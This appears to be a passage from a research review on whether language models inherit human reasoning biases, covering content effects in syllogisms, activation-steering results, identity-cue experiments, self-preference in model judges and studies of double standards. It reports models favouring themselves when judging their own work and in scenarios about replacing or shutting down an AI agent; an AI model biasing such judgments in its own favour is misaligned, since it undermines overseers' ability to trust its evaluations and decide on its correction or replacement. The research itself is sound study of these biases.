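A score of zero means believability makes no difference on average, and 100 means it entirely determines the answer. The exception gap is a similar measure, but it compares cases that differ in whose they are rather than in how believable the conclusion is.

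The researchers then averaged a model's internal activity when it called arguments valid and when it called them invalid, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, from the model's judgements of whether single statements were true. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. In the two models they examined most closely, the similarity between validity and plausibility was between 0.48 and 0.64. For two control concepts, one of them harmlessness, the similarity with validity was between −0.17 and 0.13. Across models and prompts, content effects tended to be larger when the directions for validity and plausibility were more similar.

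A correlation like this could have many causes, so the researchers also intervened on the models. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction while a model assessed an argument changed its judgment of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction changed its judgments of truth. In nine of the ten models, they found at least one layer where this reversed more than three quarters of the answers.

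The researchers also removed most of the content effect by changing the model's activity at a single layer. They subtracted its average activity during the truth task from its average activity during the validity task, then added a scaled-up version of the difference. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%. In Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 21.3 points to 4.3. These figures may overstate the improvement a little, because the researchers chose the layer that gave the best results.

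Asking the models to reason step by step also worked well, reducing the effect to 9.6 points in Qwen2.5-32B and 1.4 in Qwen3-14B. But across the ten models, it did not significantly change how closely the two directions aligned. The models apparently still represented "valid" and "true" similarly but relied less on that similarity when they could work through the argument.

### Do current models still make these errors?

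The best models have almost stopped making the human error of judging a syllogism by whether its conclusion is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares the accuracy of 14 models when logic agrees with belief and when it conflicts. The difference was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, but only 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. Training a model to reason at length does not guarantee a small difference, since a "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next with 80 billion parameters still had one of 28 points.

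Some researchers avoid the problem by using a separate program for the logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates each syllogism into formal logic and uses a theorem-proving program to decide whether it is valid.

Models still make mistakes on the selection task. Abe and colleagues tested models on 80 rules about what people must or must not do, such as a rule that nurses wear gloves if there is blood, and on 80 arbitrary rules about things like letters and numbers. The four models trained for reasoning scored 25 to 45 points higher on the rules about conduct. Qwen3-32B, for example, got 98.8% of those right but only 60% of the arbitrary ones.

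Results are more mixed for everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios about ordinary events. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. In a later set of scenarios, 79% of people correctly said colder when the item was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

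Many models had trouble with the same kinds of scenario as people. The model that matched people best, Gemma-4-12B, averaged 61% accuracy on this test, compared with 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 reached 90% and 87%, and resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

Other errors persist in capable models. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information weakens it, such as concluding that a bird can fly and then learning that it is a penguin. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer from yes to no only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised in 95.4% of such cases that the new information weakened the conclusion, but gave the right revised answer in only 20.3%. Extended reasoning largely suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

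Content effects remain common, but their size depends heavily on the model, the task and whether the model reasons before answering. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well make fewer such errors. The studies therefore give only limited support to the imitation account. If better training can make a model's reasoning less like people's, then that likeness is a poor guide to which other human habits the model still has.

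### Similar errors can arise without copying

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for content effects in models. A model might copy the bad inferences people make in its training text, or people and models might each arrive at the same shortcut because it usually works. People mostly reason about familiar things and read believable claims, so it helps to expect a believable conclusion.

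The second possibility is that a model could learn the error even from text that contains no mistakes. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that in most texts containing logical arguments, the valid arguments also have true premises. A model would then rarely see a valid argument for a false conclusion, and could learn to treat "valid" and "true" as nearly the same thing.

The stew example is similar. Many recipes describe stew getting warmer on a stove, and all of them may be accurate. A model that learned to strongly associate stew with stoves and heat could wrongly apply that association to stew on a table, even if it had never read text in which someone made that mistake.

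Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, provide the most direct evidence that models can make human errors of reasoning without copying them. They trained small networks from scratch on artificial sequences that ranked abstract items, with no human writing. One ranking appeared in 20% of the training examples. They then gave the networks statements that reversed this familiar ranking and asked about the order in the statements. When the networks had to answer at once, they usually gave the familiar order for items that weren't next to each other in the ranking, and so scored below chance. When they could work through intermediate steps, their accuracy recovered.

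People ranking animals by weight showed a comparable effect. They were more accurate when the statements matched the animals' real weights than when the statements shuffled the order. The team also tested large language models on real-world rankings, such as countries by population. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic, models were more accurate when the statements gave the true order than when they reversed it. Reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed statements in 98 of the 110 combinations.

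In the small networks, the researchers also erased the internal direction that encoded the familiar ranking. This removed the networks' tendency to follow that ranking but left their step-by-step reasoning largely intact. The error therefore came from a conflict between what a network had learned and the input it was given.

The small networks can make this kind of error without ever having read a human sentence, so finding it in ChatGPT or Claude is weak evidence that those models copied it from people. Large models may still have acquired their content effects in a different way. The researchers decided how often the familiar ranking appeared and taught the small networks a particular method of reasoning, whereas a large language model has read many examples of people reasoning badly.

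Some evidence does suggest that models have learned how different people reason. Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, tried to predict the full spread of human answers to reasoning questions, including the wrong ones. They prompted models to answer as people with different personality traits, then looked for the mixture of these prompts that best matched the human answers. The mixtures matched much better than a plain prompt did.

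This fits the idea that a model can reproduce many personas, each with its own errors. However, the researchers adjusted the mixture to fit human answers, so a closer match is partly expected, even though they tested it on held-out questions. The result also shows what a model can imitate when a prompt asks for a certain kind of person, which may be quite different from how the Assistant reasons by default.

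### Being drawn to a belief and being drawn to an advantage

Even if models copied content effects from people, it wouldn't follow that they also copied self-serving bias. A content effect pulls a reasoner toward what they already believe, while a self-serving bias pulls them toward what benefits them. The two often coincide, since people tend to believe flattering things about themselves, but they can conflict. A smoker who knows that smoking is dangerous may still look for holes in an argument for that conclusion. A content effect should make the smoker too easy on the argument, so being too hard on it would fit self-serving bias instead.

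The same conflict can arise for an AI agent. Suppose an agent has failed its last five security checks and will go offline if it fails the next one. A model must judge a logically flawed argument about whether the agent will pass. The agent is either the model itself or Harbor, the other agent from the earlier example.

| Conclusion of the flawed argument | Whose check it is | Pull of belief | Pull of advantage |
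|---|---|---|---|
| It will fail again | The model's own | Accept | Reject |
| It will fail again | Harbor's | Accept | None |
| It will pass | The model's own | Reject | Accept |
| It will pass | Harbor's | Reject | None |

Studies of content effects measure how much a model's judgement of an argument depends on whether the argument is believable. A syllogism about dogs and cats cannot measure self-serving bias, because the model has nothing to gain from either answer. A model could have a strong content effect without any self-serving bias. It would accept believable arguments and reject unbelievable ones whoever the agent was, so it would reason poorly but have an exception gap of zero. A model could also be excellent at syllogisms and still look for excuses in its own case.

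The two biases also depend on different information in the training text. A model needs only a knowledge of what is usually true to confuse "valid" with "true", but to favour itself it must distinguish its own case from someone else's and respond differently to the same facts. It could learn this from passages in which people explain their own conduct, but it might learn many everyday facts without learning from those passages whom to excuse.

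Even errors that look motivated can have another cause. Wason thought that people chose the wrong cards because they wanted to confirm the rule. Later psychologists instead proposed matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards that the rule mentions, even when the rule contains a "not" that changes which cards matter. Abe and colleagues compared the two explanations by adding negations to their rules. On rules about conduct, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly chose the card that fitted the second half of the rule 52.5% of the time when the rule mentioned what was on the card, but only 7.5% of the time when it did not. If a tendency to confirm the rule had caused these errors, the model should have chosen that card about equally often in both cases.

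The pattern was less consistent elsewhere, and on arbitrary rules the reasoning models' less frequent errors went against matching bias. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about treating a model's excuses as self-serving. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that effectively invent logical flaws in valid arguments whose conclusions contradict what they know. This closely resembles rationalizing, but the conclusions are merely implausible, and the model has no apparent stake in rejecting them.

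The two biases also respond differently when something interferes with people's reasoning. Russin and colleagues note that a time limit makes people rely more on whether a conclusion is believable. In the experiments on moral hypocrisy, holding a string of digits in memory made people's double standard disappear, although a tiring task enlarged it. The interventions are not the same, but they give some reason to think that different processes produce the two biases in people. If so, a model that reproduced one process would not necessarily reproduce the other.

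Qwen3-8B allows a rough comparison of content effects and self-favouring. Step-by-step reasoning cut its content effect on syllogisms by more than 90%, from 21.8 points to 1.4, but only halved its rate of self-favouring reversals in the replacement scenarios of Migliarini's team. This might mean that something besides a weakness in logic sustains the self-favouring. But reasoning may have helped less because a decision about replacing a company's AI system, unlike a syllogism, has no definite method that leads to the right answer. Both biases were larger when the model could not reason first, so in that respect its self-favouring resembled a human content effect.

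A content effect could produce an exception gap by itself. The table is based on the assumption that the model expects the same of itself as of Harbor. But a model's training data may include many favourable descriptions of well-known AI assistants, and it contains nothing about Harbor. If the prompt tells the model that it is one of those assistants, it may find the claim that it will pass the next check more believable than the same claim about Harbor. It would then accept weaker arguments in its own favour even if it had nothing to gain. To rule this out, a tester could first ask the model how likely each agent is to pass, and then compare only cases where it gives the same answer for both.

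## Do models favour whatever they are told they are?

People almost always know who they are, but a language model often has to infer its identity from the prompt. A researcher can therefore change a model's apparent identity with one sentence and test whether the model then favours the new identity. Lehr and colleagues did this in 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries to eight models, and the favouritism usually did shift to the new identity. This is evidence against one version of the interest account, but not against every version.

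### Sorting good and bad words

Most of the experiments used a word-pairing task. The model sees two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a shuffled list of eight pleasant words (love, peace, success) and eight unpleasant ones (war, agony, failure). It must write one of the two names after each word. Its score is the share of the 16 words it assigns in its own favour, by giving pleasant words to itself or unpleasant words to its rival. An answer that always favours the model scores 1, and even-handed or random answers average 0.5.

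When tested through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.87 and 0.98 against each rival. Claude sometimes put its own name after every word, explaining that this was to avoid attaching bad words to a competitor. The researchers left those runs out, but Claude still scored at least 0.86 with them included.

The result disappeared when the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, which developers use to connect the model to their own software. GPT-4o averaged 0.513 against Claude and 0.527 against Gemini, neither detectably different from chance. On the website, the model apparently receives hidden instructions that begin by identifying it as ChatGPT. The programming interface adds no such line, and without it GPT-4o did not seem to identify itself reliably. When the researchers asked which version of Claude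 it was, it usually replied that it was based on Claude 2.0.

The researchers then supplied the missing line themselves, and in other runs replaced it with a false one:

| What GPT-4o had to go on | Score for GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Public website | 0.984 |
| Programming interface, no identity cue | 0.527 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.943 |
| "You are Gemini Flash" | 0.002 |

In the last row, GPT-4o gave practically every pleasant word to Gemini and every unpleasant one to GPT.

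The individual runs were mostly lopsided, even though the overall figure of 0.527 is close to even. GPT came out ahead in 125 runs and Gemini in 114, with one tie. The standard deviation was 0.475, close to the maximum possible value of about 0.5. GPT-4o was therefore still giving nearly all the pleasant words to one side, and something other than its identity determined which side, perhaps the order of the names in the prompt. The identity cue seems to have determined only which side GPT-4o favoured, since it favoured one side even without the cue.

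The effect sizes also can't be compared directly with human ones. Some exceed d = 30, while the average for people explaining their successes and failures is 0.96. The human figure is calculated by dividing by the variation among people, but the model effect sizes are calculated by dividing by the variation among repeated runs of a single model. When nearly every run gives the same answer, that variation is close to zero and d becomes very large.

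The other models also followed the cue, though some only partly. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models switched to favouring the rival when the prompt gave them the rival's name. DeepSeek's score fell from 0.958 to 0.606, so it still slightly preferred its real name. Gemini 2.0 Flash switched to favouring the rival when the rival was Claude, but not when it was GPT, where its score fell from 0.989 to 0.556. The real names evidently still had some effect, which could come from a self-preference learned in training or just from the names' reputation in the training text.

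### A model called Kingo

Reputation could also explain the main result, because the line "You are Gemini Flash" might simply make Gemini more salient, along with any favourable associations from training. Lehr and colleagues checked this by inventing a language model called Kingo, made by a fictional company called Ramp AI, so that GPT-4o would have no earlier associations with it. When the prompt said "You are Kingo", GPT-4o's score for GPT over Kingo fell from 0.923 to 0.001, and it assigned every pleasant word to Ramp AI rather than OpenAI.

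Another check used the same names but denied the identity, with lines such as "You are not ChatGPT". If mentioning a name were enough, this line should also have made GPT-4o favour GPT. In two of three wordings, GPT-4o's score for GPT was instead lower after the prompt denied that it was ChatGPT (0.42 and 0.44) than after the prompt denied that it was Gemini (0.77 and 0.82). In the third wording, the score was slightly higher after the denial of ChatGPT.

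The prompt had less effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It scored between 0.71 and 0.87 for its own name whichever identity the prompt denied, so it still favoured Gemini when told it was not Gemini. The researchers conclude that mentioning a name may have some effect but that identity usually matters more. This seems right for GPT-4o but is less clear for Gemini.

They also tested whether the models were only playing a part. A model told "You are ChatGPT" might act like a proud ChatGPT to oblige the user. So they added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", reasoning that a model playing a part to oblige the user would then act unbiased. GPT-4o's score for GPT fell only from 0.943 to 0.835, although it also refused the task 65 times. Gemini's preference didn't weaken at all.

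This is a good test of whether an instruction can switch off the bias, but a weaker test of whether the model is role-playing. A father who has to judge a race neutrally may still favour his son, and an actor could portray him doing it. The contrast is also less clear under the persona selection model, where the Assistant's biases are a character's biases whether or not anyone asked for them.

The most informative variant gave the models no identity. Instead of model names, they had to pair the words with "I", "me" and "myself" or with "they", "other" and "not me". GPT-4o scored 0.999 in favour of the first group, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.780. With "we", "us" and "ourselves" against "them", "others" and "themselves", the scores were 0.977 and 0.814. Both models therefore linked "I" with "good" without being told who "I" was. However, the user typed the word "me", so it may not have referred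 to the model. The result could come from an association between words alone.

### Jordan Lee and the hospital chatbot

A preference among words might not matter in practice, so the researchers also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice. In one scenario, an employer asks about Jordan Lee, a candidate for a marketing job who believes that one AI model will revolutionise life on Earth and that its rival is overrated. The other two scenarios concern security software and a hospital chatbot, each running on one model and advertised as better than a product running on the other. The models answered on seven-point scales.

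When the prompt said it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a Lee who admired GPT an average of 5.167 and a Lee who admired Gemini 4.983. When the prompt said it was Gemini, the averages were 5.046 and 5.115. The effect of identity is the difference between the two differences:

(5.167 − 4.983) − (5.046 − 5.115) = 0.253 points

In 20 of the 24 such comparisons, the model significantly favoured the candidate or product aligned with the identity in its prompt. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its comparisons. Gemini did so in eight, showed no clear preference in three and leaned towards the other option in one.

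Most of the differences were under a quarter of a point, but ratings from the same model vary so little that small differences could still change a close decision. If you draw one rating at random for the aligned option and one for its rival, the aligned option wins 65.6% of the time. Real decisions would not change at this rate, because real candidates differ in much more than their opinion of ChatGPT. Asking for neutrality barely helped here either, lowering the aligned option's share of wins from 66.1% to 64.9% in the six versions that the researchers repeated with that instruction.

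### Whose interest would this be?

If GPT-4o had an interest in the success of the actual system OpenAI built, a false sentence in the prompt should not lead it to call that system stupid and its competitor wonderful, or to rate a hospital chatbot as safer because it runs on the competitor. The reversals are therefore evidence against a fixed interest in the real system, at least as a cause of these preferences.

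A defender of the interest account could reply that the researchers deceived the model. Someone who wrongly believes that a lottery ticket is hers will hope its number comes up, and that hope is still self-interested. GPT-4o was unsure of its identity before it received the false cue, so it had little reason to doubt the cue. On this reply, the model's interest is in "me, whoever I am". The Kingo result also fits if any persona the prompt creates has an ordinary concern for itself.

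So at least two explanations are consistent with the experiments. A model could have copied a link between "I" and "good" from human text and applied it to any name the prompt attaches to "I". Or the persona could have an interest of its own, which shifts to the new name when the persona is renamed.

The advice scenarios allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. A model gains nothing when a marketing firm hires one of its admirers, but it gets more use when a company or hospital adopts a product that runs on it. If the favouring comes from an interest in being used, identity should therefore affect the product decisions more. Averaged over the four versions of each scenario, the effect of identity was about 0.28 points for the job candidate, 0.28 for the security software and 0.41 for the hospital chatbot. The similar effects for the candidate and the software favour a plain association,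 while the larger effect for the chatbot gives the interest account a little support. But most of the excess for the chatbot comes from one pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini, and the questions differed between scenarios, so this comparison is weak evidence.

### No base model

None of the eight models was a base model, so the experiments cannot show which stage of training created the link between "I" and "good". Lehr and colleagues suggest it may have started in pretraining but say this needs further research.

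Models could plausibly have learned to link "I" with "good" in pretraining. A model that learned the tilt toward "we" that Hu and colleagues found in web text would probably do well on the pronoun test. But post-training could teach the same link even if human writers had always been modest, because developers reward the Assistant for polite, competent and helpful answers.

The results may not fully extend to newer models. The researchers used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for most of the work partly because these models could not clearly identify themselves. The four reasoning models they checked nearly always named the right model family without any cue. A model that can identify itself more reliably might reject a false identity.

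### Preferring one's own writing

Before anyone varied identity cues, the main evidence for self-preference came from models that grade text. Developers often use one model to score the answers of others, and these graders tended to favour their own answers. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this bias in all six models they examined, on translation, constrained writing and mathematical reasoning. When the models revised their answers using their own feedback, the text became more fluent but the bias grew.

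The leading rival explanation is that models favour familiar text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. If graders reward low perplexity, they will reward their own text without recognising it or having any concept of self. Wataoka and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024, and it is a form of the artefact account. Lehr and colleagues suggest that a model may instead treat a certain style as good, and so both write in that style and reward it. Some models also favour their own answers because those answers are better.

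Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove these complications by having models select text instead of writing it. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, and all ten then graded the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average marks. But the selections from Kimi K2.6, which had the largest apparent self-preference, also got some of the highest marks from nearly every other judge.

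The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores. The remaining self-preference was effectively zero, at 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. Including those two judges raised it to 0.18 points, but a more flexible analysis of all ten judges found no significant self-preference.

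Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection about half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by chance, so the models had recognisable tastes and their own selections should have been familiar to them. This argument isn't fully convincing, because familiarity in Wataoka's sense concerns wording, and the judges all read the same ready-made sentences in shuffled order. If self-preference disappears when a model's own wording is removed, the wording may well have been the cause.

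Their second experiment concerns the self more directly. They paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, then had them graded again with a label that read either "your own selection" or "another language model". The first label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the second, whoever had really made the selection. All ten models differed in this direction. Compared with the unlabelled grades, six of them both raised the scores of their "own" work and lowered the other's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the other's.

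Familiarity can't explain this, because the sentences were identical under both labels. The result fits a preference for "I", and it avoids the problem of reputation because neither label names a model. But unlike "I", the label "another language model" also identifies the author as a machine, and models may mark work down for that reason alone.

In a smaller follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility. A pure link between "I" and "good" should have raised all of these scores.

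### Do models mark down machine-made work?

In many experiments they do. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote rival versions of 30 of them, and 556 people and 13 models chose which version better matched each style. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI's version:

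| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so the AI text appears to be human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The last two rows differ by 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models. The original labels named Queneau, whose fame might have contributed to the gap, but the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" gave a similar result for the models. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported that Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 leaned towards source documents with human author names.

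Newer models mark papers down for some stated uses of AI but not others. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and changed only the section on AI use. All six AI reviewers rated the papers lower, by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale, when that section said AI had done everything. When it said AI had helped with writing, code or research, no reviewer's ratings changed significantly.

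*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found even less of an effect on judgements of logical fallacies. Judgements by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable whether the label credited a human or an AI, while the 505 human participants were more easily misled by fallacies with a human label. Labels may matter most where there is no right answer, as with literary style.

Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice against artificial creativity, partly through the human preferences used in post-training. This supports the second of three lessons a model might take from human text: to favour "I", to favour humans, or to behave like machines in fiction. However, simple copying doesn't easily explain the size of the effect, because a model that only reproduced human frequencies should show about the same gap as humans, and these models showed a gap 2.5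 times as large. People who write about AI art may be harsher than the average reader, or post-training may have amplified the prejudice.

Some evidence seems to point the other way. According to Leysen and colleagues, Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that models prefer descriptions written by a language model to other descriptions of the same items. This preference is for the text and not for a label, so it could come from familiarity rather than loyalty to other models. A model could prefer machine-written prose and still rate it lower on learning where it came from. The finding therefore doesn't support any of the three lessons very strongly.

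Among the identity-cue experiments, Kingo best supports the first lesson, because no reputation was involved. As with the replacement scenarios, a preference for humans can't explain a choice between two AIs. These experiments give little support to the third lesson, because no one threatened to switch anything off, and a fictional machine that sided with its own kind would be unlikely to mark down work for being machine-made.

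The results suggest that models favour the particular identity in their prompt. GPT-4o also favoured whichever company had supposedly made it, much as people usually extend their self-regard to their group, but the preference apparently doesn't extend to AI in general. This would make sense if the Assistant learned about itself largely from human first-person writing, in which "we" almost never includes machines.

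The reviewers' ratings are weak evidence that both preferences can operate at once. In some versions, Leysen and colleagues named the AI agent that had run the experiments. When asked for a rating alone, Claude Haiku 5.5 took off 0.07 points for an agent called Claude, 0.16 for ChatGPT and 0.17 for Gemini. Gemini 3.8 Flash took off the least for Gemini, but Gemini 3.1 Pro took off the least for Claude, and differences this small could easily be noise.

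### What a model is called and what it has just done

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in their own turn of the conversation, but that simply telling them they were its author has little effect. This appears to conflict with the results above, including the finding that a single sentence about identity can reverse GPT-4o's preferences.

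Much of the conflict disappears when the effects are put on a common scale. By "little", Khullar and colleagues mean that average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, or 5% of its range. The label "your own selection" moved scores by about 7% of the range for story ingredients and 2% for research proposals, and most of the differences in the job and software scenarios were under 4%. So in all these studies, a plain statement about the self has a small effect when the model has something substantial to judge. The effect is very large only in the word-pairing task, where no fact settles whether "peace" belongs to GPT or to Gemini, and the model has little besides the name on which to base its answer.

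The larger effect of the model's own turn still needs explaining. It may be that "You are ChatGPT" only assigns the model a character, and "you wrote this" is a claim about the past that the model can't check. When an action appears in the model's own turn, no such claim is needed because the conversation already shows the Assistant doing it.

Imitation could explain this. In human writing, someone who has just done something usually goes on to defend it, or at least doesn't denounce it in the next sentence. A model that learned to continue a speaker consistently would be lenient towards whatever that speaker had just done, and would respond much less to a user's remark about authorship. An interest in protecting its own record could also make a model lenient, but then a believable statement that it wrote the text should matter nearly as much as seeing the text in its own turn. The artefact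 account could also explain the result, because moving text from the user's turn to the model's changes the format of the conversation as well as the apparent author.

The Harbor example changes only which agent the model is told it is, so it may miss part of the exception gap. If a model's own earlier turns affect its judgement more than the name it is given, it might be much more lenient about a security check that it had just failed in the same conversation.

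## Do models excuse and judge in the way self-serving people do?

People favour themselves more in some circumstances than in others. For example, they make more excuses when a plausible one is available. If a model copied its bias from people, that bias should grow and shrink in roughly the same circumstances. The evidence so far gives only limited support to the idea that the bias was copied. Models reproduce some human patterns of judgement and self-justification, but these often don't depend on the same conditions as they do in people, and the closest matches have other plausible explanations.

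### What a copy should preserve

Pretraining rewards a model for matching human frequencies separately in each context. As a made-up example, suppose people excuse their own late reports 60% of the time when the trains were delayed and 20% of the time when the trains ran on time. The best text predictor learns both figures. A model that excused itself 40% of the time in both cases might match the human average, but it would be a poor copy of how people behave.

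This argument only works for conditions that people write down. People who apologise in writing often mention a delayed train, but they rarely mention that they were memorising a string of digits. If a model doesn't respond to a condition that people rarely write down, that is little evidence about where its bias came from. Post-training could also remove the base model's learned response to a condition.

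A match between model and human behaviour can also mislead, because it supports copying only if the other explanations would not predict it too. Any process that produces excuses will work better when there is a good excuse to find, whether the model copied the process from people, learned it from rewards or uses it to protect itself. Migliarini's team found that models reversed themselves most when two systems had similar scores, but this is weaker evidence of copying than it appears, since all three explanations predict it.

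### Condemning someone for using base rates

Vitali and Banaji's experiments are the most direct comparison of models and people on hypocrisy. They repeated a study that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji ran with people in 2019. In the main experiment, 348 people had answered two sets of questions, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each answered the same questions in 840 sessions.

The first set is about a man and a woman who work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Participants estimate how likely the man is to be the pilot. They then learn which of the two spoke to air traffic control and estimate again. Unrelated trivia questions follow.

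The second set is about a man and a woman who have both performed surgery. Person X says the man is more likely to be a doctor. Participants rate this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, with 4 as neutral.

Before hearing about air traffic control, people put the chance that the man was the pilot at a median of 80%, compared with 90% for GPT-4o and 95% for Claude. All three therefore used the base rates of men and women in the job, yet all three then marked Person X down. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, depending on the quality, while GPT-4o's median was 2 for every quality and Claude's was 1. Claude gave the lowest possible marks for fairness and justness in all 840 sessions.

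Vitali and Banaji call this Bayesian hypocrisy, after Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a base rate with new evidence. They conclude that a human failing has spread to the models and is stronger in them.

### Is Person X simply wrong?

The models' beliefs about hospitals complicate this conclusion. In another experiment, the researchers asked models and people what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery. Claude answered exactly zero for nurses in all 420 sessions, and GPT-4o did so in more than 99% of them, compared with only about 35% of people.

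Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who has performed surgery is a doctor and not a nurse:

P(doctor | surgery) = P(doctor) × P(surgery | doctor) / [P(doctor) × P(surgery | doctor) + P(nurse) × P(surgery | nurse)]

Suppose the base rate of being a doctor is 70% for the man and 30% for the woman, and that 50% of doctors and 15% of nurses perform surgery. These figures are close to people's average answers. The probability of being a doctor is then 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.045), or 89%, for the man and 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.105), or 59%, for the woman, so Person X is right.

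If no nurse ever performs surgery, the last term is zero and both probabilities are 100%, whatever the base rates. By the models' own figures, Person X is wrong, so a model can call the statement inaccurate without applying a double standard. In every session, just before reading about Person X, both models rated the man and the woman as equally likely to be doctors, and 79% of people did the same.

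Vitali and Banaji consider the related objection that a model may take Person X to be speaking from prejudice rather than statistics. They reply that the same model had just judged a man more likely in the same session. But the models preferred the man most strongly before they had any evidence about who did the pilot's work, while Person X spoke after learning that both people had operated. A consistent reasoner could answer these two questions differently.

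A better reply is that, in their data, both models rated men as more likely to be the pilot when the models' own figures gave no reason to. The models nearly always answered that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control, so whoever did speak to it had to be the pilot. Yet GPT-4o put the average probability that this person was the pilot at 97.8% for a man and 92.1% for a woman, and Claude put it at 99.5% and 95.5%. These gaps of 4 to 6 percentage points are a small version of the mistake the models condemned in Person X.

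Even this inconsistency depended on the order of the questions. The models' median estimate was 100% when they first had to say how many flight attendants speak to air traffic control, and 95% when that question came last. People's median was 90% in both cases. The models may therefore have leaned towards men more because they hadn't worked through their own assumptions than because they made an exception for themselves.

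### Butchers, firefighters and a trained norm

People are much harsher on Person X when the job in question is a doctor's than when it is a butcher's, a firefighter's or a construction worker's. If the models copied the human habit, they should show a similar difference. This table gives the average rating of Person X, followed by how often the participants had themselves just said that the man was more likely to have the job:

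| Job | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.28 (7%) | 1.81 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| Butcher | 3.48 (36%) | 2.85 (4%) | 1.06 (0%) |
| Firefighter | 3.54 (40%) | 2.50 (0%) | 2.39 (61%) |
| Construction worker | 3.82 (42%) | 3.58 (44%) | 1.54 (1%) |

In their main text, Vitali and Banaji say that the models condemned Person X whatever the job and did not reproduce the human differences between jobs. But their supplementary results show large differences between jobs in both models. GPT-4o was harshest about doctors and most lenient about construction workers, as people were. Claude was almost as harsh about butchers as about doctors.

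In each column, the average rating is generally higher for jobs where the participants more often agreed with Person X, which may explain these differences. Any judge who gives lower ratings to statements they disagree with would produce this pattern, so GPT-4o's partial match with people is weak evidence of copying.

The firefighter case is the best evidence of a real double standard. It avoids the difficulty about nurses, since people who aren't firefighters do sometimes put out fires. In 61% of sessions, Claude said the man was more likely to be a firefighter, but it rated Person X only 2.39 on average for saying so. The ratings varied so little that Claude must have given Person X low ratings in many of the sessions where it had just given the same answer. People agreed with Person X less often than Claude did, but gave an average rating of 3.54.

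This double standard may still have nothing to do with favouring oneself. Developers train assistants to avoid stereotypes, and a model may apply that norm more strongly when asked whether a remark about men and women is "fair" than when asked to choose the more likely option. It would then call the remark unfair no matter who had made it. The models never rated their own answers, so the experiment can't rule this out or measure an exception gap.

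Several details fit the explanation that the models learned a norm in training. Vitali and Banaji correctly predicted, before collecting their data, that Claude would be the harsher judge because Anthropic trains it on explicit written principles. Claude's answers were also far more uniform than people's. In the doctor case, 28% of people gave Person X the lowest mark for all four qualities, while Claude did so in 99.5% of sessions. A model that had only learned how often people give each answer would have varied much more. People also often called Person X "sexist", while the models tended to use more procedural words such as "gender" and "outdated".

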